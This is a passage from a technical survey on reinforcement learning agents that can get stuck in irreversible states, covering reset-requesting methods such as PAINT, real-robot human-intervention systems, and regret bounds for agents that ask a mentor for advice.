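The robot with ten levers could usually detect when it had fallen into a trap. A real robot has to detect this from camera images and joint readings. If it asks for help too early, it wastes part of its budget, and if it asks too late, it stays in the trap and learns nothing. In simulation, agents have learned to recognise traps well enough to train for three million steps with about a hundred resets. On real robots, some training methods from 2026 need far less human help than earlier ones, but mainly because they replace human corrections with automatic ones.

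### When resets are rare and the agent can't ask

EARL, the 2021 benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, consists of six simulated tasks in which resets are rare and the agent can't request one. The table compares a standard algorithm that gets frequent resets with the best of up to four algorithms that get rare ones. The highest possible score is 1 in the first three tasks, and the other three have their own scales, on which higher is better.

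| Task | Steps between resets, frequent and rare | Score with frequent resets | Best score with rare resets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a mug on a coaster | 200 and 200,000 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Close a door | 300 and 200,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 200 and 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Operate a microwave, burners and cabinets | 400 and 100,000 | 1,204 | −2,639 |
| Move a light bulb with a four-fingered hand | 400 and 400,000 | 2,029 | 729 |
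| Walk a legged robot to a spot in a pen | 1,000 and 100,000 | −42 | −186 |

One of the four algorithms has no strategy for practising. Another alternates between doing the task and undoing it, and a third alternates between doing the task and searching for unfamiliar states. The fourth sets practice goals that get gradually harder. It ran only on the first three tasks because it uses demonstrations, and the other tasks don't provide any.

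The peg task is the most instructive failure because the table has raised edges that stop the peg from rolling off. Sharma and colleagues explain that agents without frequent resets drift away from the starting and goal states, so they rarely make an attempt they can learn from. The peg stayed stuck around the box, and the legged robot wandered far from its goals. An MDP can therefore be ergodic, or close to it, and still be very hard to learn in without resets. In the peg task, an agent that asks for help only when it cannot recover on its own would never ask for it.

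Where learning with rare resets worked, the resulting policies coped better with varied starting positions. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from positions all over the table, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance. The policy that had practised undoing the task lost 14.3%, and the one trained on gradually harder goals lost 2%.

### Teaching an agent what being stuck looks like

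Xie and colleagues let the agent ask. They removed the raised edges from the peg task and narrowed the table, so that the peg could fall off for good. In the mug task, they drew a boundary beyond which the gripper can't pick the mug up again. Their method is called PAINT, for "proactive agent interventions", and in these two tasks it works in rounds:

1. The agent practises the task, alternating with a second policy that takes it back to states like those in a set of demonstrations.
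2. At every step, a small neural network called the reversibility classifier estimates the probability $\hat R(s)$ that the current state is reversible.
3. If the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent takes 300 random actions and then requests a reset.
4. A person resets the scene and labels the states that the agent has visited since the last reset.
5. The classifier trains on all the labels so far, and the next round begins.

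The label $R(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is reversible and 0 otherwise. The random actions in the third step give the classifier more varied examples of irreversible states. In a maze task, the agent learned less efficiently without these actions. On a real robot, though, 300 random movements next to a dropped object could do more damage.

The labels also teach the agent to stay out of trouble. PAINT replaces the reward for any action that leads to an irreversible state with $R_{\min} - \epsilon$, where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest reward that the environment gives and $\epsilon$ is an extra penalty. Without outside help, an agent in an irreversible state stays in one, so it would receive this reward at every later step. The total is

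$$\frac{R_{\min}-\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the lowest reward is 0, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, knocking the mug out of reach is worth −10. Most reinforcement learning algorithms would reach such a figure slowly, by updating each estimate from the next one. PAINT writes it in directly. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy afterwards. The update is

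$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right] & \text{if } R(s') = 1, \\[4pt] \dfrac{R_{\min}-\epsilon}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } R(s') = 0. \end{cases}$$

The agent therefore doesn't need to spend thousands of steps with the mug out of reach to learn that such states are worthless. States from the current round have no labels yet, so PAINT uses an average of the two cases for them, weighted by $\hat R(s')$.

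If outcomes are deterministic, then under any policy, any positive $\epsilon$ makes every action that keeps the agent in reversible states worth more than every action that doesn't. The proof for random outcomes is much more restrictive. Suppose one action always leads to a reversible state and another does so with probability $\eta$. The proof requires $\eta$ to be below $1-\gamma$, so with a discount factor of 0.99, it applies only if the second action gets the agent stuck more than 99% of the time. Even at $\eta = 0.005$, the extra penalty has to exceed the whole range of ordinary rewards. A push that drops the mug one time in ten is far outside the theorem's conditions, although the agent can still learn from experience that it is a bad idea.

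In the experiments, $\epsilon$ was 0 for two of the four tasks. The paper gives it as −0.1 for the mug and peg tasks, but Xie and colleagues presumably mean a penalty of 0.1, since a value of −0.1 would reward the agent for getting stuck.

They also prove a limit on the harm done by classifier errors. Let $G$ be the largest possible difference between two values of $Q$. If $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward, then

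$$G = \frac{R_{\max} + \epsilon - R_{\min}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $\hat R(s)$ is never further than $\delta$ from the true label, the policy that looks best under the estimates falls short of the best achievable value by at most

$$\frac{2\,\delta\,G}{1-\gamma}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $G$ is 110 and the possible loss is $22{,}000\,\delta$, so the bound is informative only if $\delta$ is below 0.005. One badly misjudged state anywhere makes the bound useless, and training reduces the classifier's average error on visited states, not its worst error. The theorem is a reason to want an accurate classifier, but it doesn't guarantee that PAINT's is accurate enough.

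### Finding the moment of the mistake

Labelling every state as reversible or irreversible would take one judgement for each step the robot takes. Xie and colleagues avoid most of this work by using the fact that, without outside help, every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. Each run therefore switches from reversible to irreversible states at most once, and a person can find the switch by binary search.

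Suppose the mug goes out of reach at step 310 of a 500-step run. The person first checks step 250, where the mug is still in reach, and then step 375, where it is out of reach, so the mistake happened between them. The person then checks steps 312, 281, 296, 304, 308, 310 and 309, and finds that 310 is the first irreversible state. This takes nine labels instead of 500. The number of labels grows with the logarithm of the run's length, so a run of 25,000 steps takes at most 15.

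The maze task had 200,000 steps, divided into 400 episodes of 500 steps each. PAINT used 3,260 labels in total, or about eight per episode. The two safe-learning methods in the comparison used one label per step.

| Task | Resets | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mug on a coaster | 80 | 1,021 |
| Peg insertion | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running cheetah | About 750 | 8,748 |
| Maze | One every 500 steps | 3,260 |

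On the mug and peg tasks, PAINT needed up to 15 times fewer resets than the earlier methods, and its requests became rarer as training went on. Reducing the number of resets was not enough by itself, since a version of the agent that could not ask for them made no meaningful progress with only ten scheduled resets.

The simulated cheetah gets no scheduled resets. It has to run at a speed that changes every 500 steps, and it is stuck once it flips onto its back. PAINT reached its final performance after about 750 resets. A competing method needed about as many, even though it received a signal from the simulator at every step indicating whether the cheetah had flipped, so PAINT lost little on this task by having to detect flips itself.

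The maze provides less evidence about when to ask, because a reset comes every 500 steps whatever the agent does, and the classifier's warning only makes the agent switch to random actions. By the end of training, the classifier marked everything away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including places from which the agent could easily have returned. Xie and colleagues consider this helpful because it narrows the search, but an agent with a limited number of resets would waste them if it asked for help in such places.

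The threshold of 0.5 seems reasonable. Xie and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 on the tasks where the agent can ask for help. A threshold of 0.5 gave high success with few resets on all of them, while 0.9 sometimes did worse. They also tried having the agent ask whenever its estimated future reward was low. On the mug task, this halved the number of resets, but the final policy was considerably worse.

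### What the reset counts leave out

The agent used 80 resets on the mug task, but it had received 100 demonstrations and 1,000 examples of irreversible states before training. On the peg task it received 24 demonstrations and no such examples, so the 124 resets it used there better indicate how many an agent needs when it has to discover irreversible states itself.

Labeling also takes time, nearly six hours for the peg task if a person needs ten seconds to judge each recorded state. To reduce this, Xie and colleagues tried requesting labels in the maze only where the classifier was unsure, and the agent did about as well with fewer than 100 labels. They haven't shown that this works on the robot tasks.

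People also make mistakes, and one wrong answer sends the rest of a binary search to the wrong part of the run. When 20% of the labels for trapped states in the maze were wrong, Xie and colleagues had to ask for the labels of ten neighbouring states each time and take the majority answer. Even then, the agent succeeded only 60% of the time.

A more serious weakness is that the classifier can't recognise a kind of trap it hasn't been trained on. If the agent first encounters one late in training, the classifier may label it reversible, and the agent then won't request a reset. In the mug and peg tasks, a scheduled reset limits the delay to 200,000 or 100,000 steps. The cheetah task has no scheduled reset, so one missed flip could in principle waste the rest of the run.

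PAINT also has no limit on resets, so its rule for requesting them doesn't depend on how many are left. With 50 resets available, an agent that behaved as PAINT did on the mug task would have used them all before training ended, without becoming more selective as they ran out. All of these results come from simulation.

### Other signs that an agent is stuck

An agent can also use its own failures to decide when to ask for a reset. In Leave No Trace, the agent learns a return policy that undoes its work, and it requests a reset if this policy fails to reach a starting state in $N$ attempts. Eysenbach and colleagues tested different values of $N$ on their puck-pushing task. With one attempt, the agent used 64% fewer resets than in ordinary episodic training. Allowing four attempts cut resets by a further factor of 2.5, to about a seventh of the ordinary number, but the agent's reward fell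 by almost a quarter, presumably because it spent longer stuck before asking.

This rule needs no labels, but it can't tell whether returning from a state is impossible or the agent just hasn't learned how yet. Early in training, the agent hasn't learned how for nearly every state. PAINT needed far fewer resets than Leave No Trace in tests by Xie and colleagues, but in those tests Leave No Trace requested a reset after a single failed 300-step attempt to return. Given the results with the puck, allowing more attempts would probably have reduced the difference.

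An experiment on a real robot provides some evidence against using a count of failures to decide when to call a person. Telrandhe and Sharma compared two rules for their cube-moving arm. Under the original rule, the arm called a person only when the cube was out of place. There were five interventions in 31 minutes of robot time, and 79% of attempts succeeded. The other rule, which they modelled on Leave No Trace, also made the arm call after two failures in a row. There were six interventions in 20 minutes, and 66% of attempts succeeded.

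The extra calls may not have helped because two failures in a row didn't mean that the arm was stuck. In the records, the attempt after a failure to place the cube succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Telrandhe and Sharma then replayed the records with a rule that weighs the expected gain from a reset against the person's time. The rule would not have called the person at any of the ten points they checked. The records cover only five sessions, with policies that had stopped learning, and the difference in success rates could easily be chance.

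A third kind of evidence is the order in which things happen. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to predict which of two states from the same run came first. A whole mug always comes before a broken one, so the network learns to predict that order with confidence. If the arm slides a mug back and forth, either position can come first. When the network can confidently predict the order of two states, the change from the first to the second is probably hard to undo.

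The network learns without human labels, but the guarantee is weak. Let the score of an action be the estimated probability that the state before it also occurs after it. If the agent gives every action a probability above $\rho$, then an action that it can undo within $K$ steps scores at least $\rho^K/2$. With $\rho = 0.1$ and a return that takes five steps, this lower bound is 0.000005, so the network would have to distinguish a score that small from zero to recognize that the action can be undone. The network may also judge an action irreversible only because the agent hasn't learned to undo it. For example, an agent that hasn't learned to take a mug off a coaster always sees the mug on the table before it sees the mug on the coaster.

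Grinsztajn and colleagues used the score to penalise or block risky actions. Xie and colleagues used it to decide when to request resets, and found that this required many more resets than PAINT on the mug and peg tasks. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out two likely problems. The network compares only states within a fixed number of steps of each other, so it misses slower ways back, and it uses a single threshold that must be retuned for each environment. Its alternative is to keep a running estimate of how often the agent actually returns within $K$ steps.

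### Real robots in 2026

*Find Something You Can't Do* reports the closest real-world counterpart to PAINT's reset counts. In one six-hour run, a robot attempted tabletop tasks 456 times, and a person had to restore the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes. Training raised the success rate on eight tasks from 55% to 71.9%.

The robot avoids most resets by choosing a task that suits the current scene. If a cube is already in the bowl, it can practise taking the cube out. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, identifies the possible tasks, and the system favours those with a low recent success rate. The paper argues that a robot able to restore any scene would already have much of the skill it is meant to learn.

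Most other recent robot studies measure how much of the training a person spends steering the robot. They build on HIL-SERL, in which an operator watches the robot and takes over with a hand controller when it goes wrong. The robot learns from both these corrections and its own attempts. Most of these takeovers have little to do with irreversible states. According to *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the main burden on the operator comes from attempts that are safe but make no progress.

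Their system detects stalled progress instead. It estimates how close the robot is to finishing and adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate. A single bad step doesn't trigger it, because a robot often must back off briefly to get a better grip. When progress has stalled for long enough, a second policy steers the robot towards a promising state from an earlier attempt, and the person handles whatever is left. On five tasks with a real arm, human control fell from 34.3% of steps to 14.6%, and average success rose from 81% to 88%.

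AutoSERL, from *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replaces many of the operator's corrections with guidance from a single recorded demonstration. According to the paper, the arm needs correcting when it hovers around one spot, when faulty value estimates drive it away from the object, or when it risks hitting or getting caught on an obstacle.

In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared these systems with a newer one that learns when to use each of three controllers. The first is the robot's own policy, the second steers the robot back towards a demonstrated path, and the third is a program with the steps of the task built in. The system loses a little reward each time it uses either form of assistance. It occasionally has to let the robot's policy run alone, because otherwise it might keep assisting without detecting that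 the policy had improved.

| Method | Steps under human control | Average success on five tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HIL-SERL | 54.03% | 83.67% |
| UniIntervene | 18.84% | 83.67% |
| AutoSERL | 14.29% | 73.67% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 89.67% |

Training took between 29 and 131 minutes per task. In the longest task, moving a ring, a person controlled the arm for 0.3% of the time, or about 24 seconds. This is a very large reduction in human control, but the robot still received assistance on 56% of all steps, nearly all of it automatic. When Lin and colleagues removed the task-specific program, the robot's policy never succeeded on either of the two tasks they tested. Much of the human effort has therefore moved from steering the robot to writing that program.

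Rates of human control are also hard to compare between studies. With HIL-SERL, the share of human control on a whiteboard-wiping task was 30.5% in Deng and colleagues' study and 63.1% in Lin and colleagues' study, although both studies used the same model of arm and reached the same final success rate. The operators' habits may account for much of the difference. Neither figure includes the time a person spends watching the robot or putting objects back between attempts.

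People are not especially good at judging when a robot needs help either. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in controlling robots supervised simulated robots during training. They tended to step in when progress stalled, which is also the signal Deng and colleagues' system uses. But the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the person and task.

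More help isn't always better, even when the help is competent. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of interventions strongly affected how well training converged, and that a robot in an uncertain situation often learned more by exploring within safe limits than from frequent guidance. In its protocol, the operator completes the task in the first three to five episodes, then gives the robot more room to explore. If the robot fails five times in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again.

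The best time for a person to step in may be just before a mistake becomes permanent. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), an operator takes over when failure is close but still avoidable, for example when the gripper starts to open before it is lined up with a plate. The operator's share of the recorded steps fell from 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end. PAINT would ask for help only after the mistake had become permanent, but it wouldn't need anyone to watch the robot constantly.

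## What can be proved when the agent asks for advice before it acts?

An agent that requests a reset gets help only after something has gone wrong, but an agent can instead ask a mentor what to do before it acts. Plaut and colleagues prove that such an agent can earn almost as much reward as its mentor while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent and nobody ever resets the environment. The proof assumes that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn, that the mentor's answers carry over to similar states, and that the agent can tell when a state is unfamiliar. The result also holds for a bad mentor, but it is then of little use. The total number of questions may also be very large.

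### Repair and prevention

Advice can prevent an agent from misplacing a mug, breaking a mug or making a surgical error. A reset can put the misplaced mug back on the table, but it can't mend the broken one or undo the surgical error.

A reset also adds a transition that the MDP lacked, such as the one from the floor to the table, whereas advice adds none. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the agent an extra action that hands the choice to an advisor, whose action then affects the environment exactly as if the agent had taken it. The mug still can't leave the floor, so the MDP remains non-ergodic, with infinite diameter. But the agent can now learn that an action is safe before trying it.

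When the mentor knows the answer, advice is far more efficient than resets. The robot with ten levers needed nine resets to be certain of reaching the good lever, and 45 when it had to get through five such rooms. With a mentor who knows the levers, it needs only one question per room. But the agent has to ask before the mug is on the floor. After that, advice is useless, because the mentor can only choose among the arm's own movements.

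If there are finitely many states and the mentor always does the same thing in each, the agent can ask once per state and copy the answer from then on. A fixed budget of as many questions as there are states therefore guarantees no regret relative to the mentor. But a robot whose state consists of 12 continuous numbers will almost never see the same state twice, so it has to judge whether an old answer still applies.

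### Applying old answers to new states

In Plaut and colleagues' model, each state is a point in $n$-dimensional space. At every step, the agent sees the state and decides whether to ask the mentor for advice. If it asks, it sees the mentor's action before choosing its own. It knows the number of steps $T$ in the run and a set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the mentor's. It knows nothing about the environment and never observes a reward.

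The agent's regret is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, it is $T-1$.

The agent can use old answers in new states because the model assumes local generalization. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ does not cause a catastrophe, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action in $s$. For some constant $L$ and every pair of states $s$ and $s'$,

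$$\left|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \;\le\; L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert.$$

The left side compares two actions in the same state $s$, the one the mentor would take there and the one the mentor would take in $s'$. Suppose the state is the mug's distance from the edge of the table, $L$ is 0.02 per centimetre, and the mentor gave the mug a hard push at 20 cm. At 19.5 cm, the same push is at most one percentage point riskier than whatever the mentor would do there. At 5 cm it could be 30 points riskier, so what the mentor did at 20 cm is not much of a guide.

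The assumption can fail if the coordinates represent the situation badly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, size is a bad coordinate, and a better encoding would put the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or the encoding, but it needs the distance from the current state to the nearest relevant earlier one.

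The theorem about reward applies the same assumption to transitions. If the agent in state $s$ takes the action that the mentor would take in $s'$ instead of the one the mentor would take in $s$, the probability that the next state lies in any given set changes by at most $L\lVert s-s'\rVert$.

### Failing despite a perfect mentor

Local generalization alone is not enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, then in the worst case the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as $T$ grows, even though the mentor never would.

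The construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. Each state is a random number in that interval, and the agent chooses between two actions. In each section one action is completely safe and the other slightly dangerous, and the agent learns nothing about the others from an answer in one section. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and $L$ is 1. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If half of its guesses are wrong, it takes the dangerous action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000.

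Local generalization limits the harm each mistake can do, but not the number of mistakes. Limiting the number requires the mentor's policy to come from a set $\Pi$ that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of states on which the policies in $\Pi$ produce every possible assignment of the two actions. If every policy in $\Pi$ pushes the mug only when it is further from the edge than some threshold, the VC dimension is 1, because no such policy pushes a nearer mug and leaves a further one alone.

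A finite VC dimension is enough if the states are $\sigma$-smooth, meaning that no region is ever more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it is under some fixed distribution. For a robot with continuous positions, smoothness requires some randomness in where each move ends. If the environment can produce any state, a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, has to be finite, and it is infinite for thresholds on a line.

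A learnable mentor is not enough by itself either. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues show in the 2024 paper that this is too strong a requirement, even with smooth states and a finite VC dimension.

### The rule for asking

With both assumptions in place, the algorithm is fairly simple. At each step:

1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action, based on the mentor's past answers.
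2. The agent keeps a list of the unfamiliar states in which it has asked, with the mentor's answers. It finds the nearest one in which the mentor took the proposed action.
3. If that state is further away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, or if there is none, the agent asks, does what the mentor shows, and adds the state to the list.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks at random with probability $k/T$ at each step, so that the learning algorithm gets feedback in familiar states too. In a familiar state, it takes the proposed action even if the mentor's answer differs. A practical version would presumably follow the mentor's answer.

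The second step compares the current state only with states where the mentor took the proposed action. Suppose the mentor pushed the mug when it was 20 cm from the edge and stopped at 5 cm, and $\varepsilon$ is 3 cm. At 6 cm, the learning algorithm proposes a push. The agent has a recorded answer from only 1 cm away, but that answer was to stop. The nearest recorded push was 14 cm away, so the agent asks.

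### Three reductions

Plaut and colleagues chain together three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another. For example, with a one-dimensional state, a million steps and $L=1$, the algorithm uses about 32,000 random questions and a threshold of 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

If a learning algorithm sees the mentor's action after every step, the number of mistakes it makes in predicting that action over $T$ steps grows only like $\log T$. If it sees the action on only $k$ of the $T$ steps, chosen at random, it makes at most $T/k$ times as many mistakes over the whole run as it would make in $k$ steps with constant feedback. Here $T/k$ is about 32.

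Limiting the agent's mistakes in predicting the mentor also limits the risk of catastrophe. In an unfamiliar state, the agent copies the mentor. In a familiar state, a wrong action adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk, so the 32 mistakes add at most about 3 percentage points over the entire run. The list of unfamiliar states can't grow too long. Except for the few in which the proposal was wrong, states with the same answer lie more than $\varepsilon$ apart, and only a limited number of such points fit into a bounded region.

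*From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.* The guarantee about avoiding catastrophe extends to reward without any change to the algorithm. A wrong action may put the agent on a different path from the mentor's, but the agent can then lose at most one unit of reward per step, or $T$ units in all. A 3% chance of leaving the mentor's path therefore reduces expected reward by at most about 32,000 units out of a million.

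Because a single mistake can cause a loss of $T$ units, the total added risk, not just the risk per step, has to shrink as $T$ grows. The agent achieves this by being more cautious from the start of a longer run. In one dimension, the threshold is 0.01 for a run of 10,000 steps and 0.001 for a run of a million.

### The final theorem

The final theorem covers two cases. Either $\Pi$ has finite VC dimension $d$ and the states are $\sigma$-smooth for some $\sigma > 0$, or $\Pi$ has finite Littlestone dimension $d$ and the states can be anything, which counts as $\sigma = 0$. With

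$$k = T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon = T^{\frac{-1}{n+1}},$$

the regret and the expected number of questions $Q$ satisfy

$$\text{Reg}(T) \in O\!\left(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\,(d\log T + \sigma^{+})\right),$$

$$Q(T) \in O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\,\big(d + \sigma^{+} + \mathbb{E}[\text{diam}(\mathbf{s})^n]\big)\right).$$

These bounds hold for every environment of the chosen kind in which the transitions and the mentor satisfy local generalization with constant $L$. $O$ omits constant factors, $\sigma^{+}$ is $1/\sigma$ (or 0 if $\sigma = 0$), and $\text{diam}(\mathbf{s})$ is the largest distance between any two states that the agent visits. The reward function can be any function with values between 0 and 1. The theorem covers two actions, but running one copy of the learning algorithm per action extends it to more.

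The exponent is below 1, so regret per step and questions per step both approach zero as $T$ grows. This answers a question that Plaut and colleagues left open in 2024, when they could guarantee that the agent avoids catastrophe but not that it earns much reward. They know of no earlier guarantee of this kind for multichain MDPs with infinitely many states.

### The price in questions

The exponent approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. The table gives $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ for a run of a million steps, omitting the other factors, and the run length at which this expression amounts to one question per 100 steps.

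| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Steps until the average is 1 in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32,000 | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 100,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 320,000 | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 530,000 | $10^{44}$ |
| 12, as in the mug task | 590,000 | $10^{52}$ |

The regret bound has the same exponent and an extra logarithm. With $d$, $\sigma$ and $L$ all equal to 1, the bound after a million steps is about 470,000 units in one dimension. In ten dimensions it is more than a million, which is more than the agent could lose.

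The three reductions allow a lower exponent. Setting $k = T^{2n/(2n+1)}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-2/(2n+1)}$ lowers the one-dimensional figure from 32,000 to 10,000, with regret of the same order. In ten dimensions, it lowers the figure by only about 3%.

Traps may not be the main reason the regret bound is so high. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent in its regret bound, although it assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake. Both results concern infinite state spaces, which take a huge number of samples to cover when they have many dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded data, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

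### Outdoing a mentor who is merely safe

An agent that never observes its reward can't set out to beat its mentor. Kosoy's agent can, because it knows the reward in each state. The regret in this case is relative to the *best* policy, and the mentor only has to be "$\epsilon$-sane". This means that in every state, the mentor

- never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, and
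- takes an optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$.

A mentor who never knocks the mug off the table but otherwise moves it at random would qualify. Copying this mentor would keep the mug safe but earn little reward.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes a possible environment and a possible mentor. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under *every* hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, because sane mentors never take unsafe ones. If not, the agent lets the mentor act. The mentor's action rules out some hypotheses, and the agent also drops any that have become too improbable.

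Let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps the agent plans for. The total regret is of order $H^{3/4}$, and the number of questions is of order $H^{1/4}$ with high probability. If $H$ is a million, that is about 32,000 units of regret and 32 questions, ignoring the other factors.

Those factors matter, though, because with ten hypotheses, two actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a modest penalty for ordinary mistakes, the regret bound is informative only when $H$ is above about 55 million, even if the unknown constant is 1. Plaut and colleagues write that the bound grows linearly with the number of states, but the bound contains the number of hypotheses instead. The list of hypotheses has to include the true one.

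### Does the result need an ergodic MDP?

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), a forum post with an earlier version of this result, assumes in one proof that every state is reachable from the start, and discards any that are not. Michael Cohen commented on the post that discarding states might leave only one, and that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs, which would have made it irrelevant here.

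The text of the post doesn't support this. Reachability only requires a path from the start to each state, whereas ergodicity also requires a path back. A mug that starts on the table can reach the floor, so the floor stays in the model whether or not the mug can get back. The agent could never enter the discarded states, so removing them changes nothing. The assumption also appears only in the proof of an extension to states where the mentor is unreliable, not in the proof of the main theorem.

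The definition of a sane mentor also shows that traps are allowed. In an ergodic MDP, no action can lower the best achievable long-run average, so requiring the mentor to avoid such actions would be pointless. Kosoy also opens the 2019 paper with an example of a trap and derives the bound without assuming that there are no traps.

Cohen also rightly questioned the post's claim that standard regret bounds apply only to learning in episodes. UCRL2's bound, for example, doesn't require episodes, but it requires a communicating MDP. The 2019 paper correctly states that most known bounds assume either episodes or an environment without traps.

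### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020) later studied the same problem in a much more general setting in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They describe Kosoy's 2019 result as a bound for a "(non-ergodic) MDP", but they don't assume an MDP. In their setting, what happens next can depend on the entire history. They do assume that the true environment is on the agent's list of possible world-models, which can be infinite.

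The agent takes world-models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case across these models. A higher $\beta$ brings in less probable models, which makes the agent more pessimistic.

Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent needs a mentor to show it better options. At each step, it randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. The agent lets the real mentor act if the modeled mentor's value in the modeled world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

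Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability that the agent asks for advice goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, and the agent learns to favour the better one.

On its own, this guarantee is weak, because it scores the agent only from the state it has reached. A separate theorem covers disasters. Take any event $E$ that has never happened, such as the arm breaking a mug. The agent's list includes a world-model $\mu_E$ that matches the real world until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. While that model is among those that count, causing $E$ has a worst case of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the model's initial probability,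 the chance that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

With an initial probability of 0.001, the agent needs $\beta = 0.99999$ to keep this chance to 1%. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, as long as a computer could recognise it within certain limits on time and memory. But the mentor may still cause $E$, and the agent may then repeat it. The agent would also need far too much computation to be built in practice, and the theorems don't limit how long it takes to match the mentor.

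### Asking what a policy would do

The learner in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* asks for records of what its own policies would do, so it doesn't need a mentor who knows the right action. But someone must be able to run a possibly fatal policy without suffering the consequences, which in practice seems to require a simulator or a spare copy of the environment.

In grid worlds, this learner did better than R-MAX and UCRL. But Plaut and colleagues (2024) argue that both its regret and its number of requests can grow linearly in the worst case. The bounds depend on roughly how bad an irreversible action can be, so the guarantee weakens as the potential harm increases.

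| Result | Guarantee | Help | Main requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plaut and colleagues | Close to the mentor's reward | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ questions | Local generalization and a learnable mentor |
| Kosoy | Close to the best possible reward | About $H^{1/4}$ questions | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth |
| Cohen and Hutter | At least the mentor's value, eventually | Probability of asking goes to zero | A list that includes the truth, and vast computing power |
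| *Active Roll-outs* | A form of regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ | About $\log T$ recorded steps | A way to run policies without consequences |

### How good does the mentor have to be?

Low regret relative to a bad mentor means little, because an agent that breaks the mug in every run has no regret if the mentor does the same. Plaut and colleagues reply in the 2024 paper that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better to avoid the application. This is sensible, but it excludes tasks that nobody can yet do safely. Kosoy similarly admits in the 2017 post that the theory can't cover the use of AI to prevent catastrophes, because it assumes that the mentor can already avoid them all.

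Kosoy's agent is also sensitive to rare errors by the mentor, because it infers that any action the mentor might take is safe. A person who makes a fatal mistake once in a thousand times does not meet the definition of a sane mentor, and the agent could learn to repeat the mistake.

A mentor has an easier job in one respect than a supervisor who watches the agent and steps in, because the mentor only has to act well. Cohen and Hutter note that a supervisor may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even one too complicated for that person ever to take by accident.

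All these models also assume that the mentor is available and answers before the agent's next action. This works for a robot arm, which can wait, but not for a helicopter in a gust of wind. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available, and suggest that agents might also learn caution from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as people do after food poisoning. Their current model doesn't include this kind of learning.

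### Can the agent tell when a state is unfamiliar?

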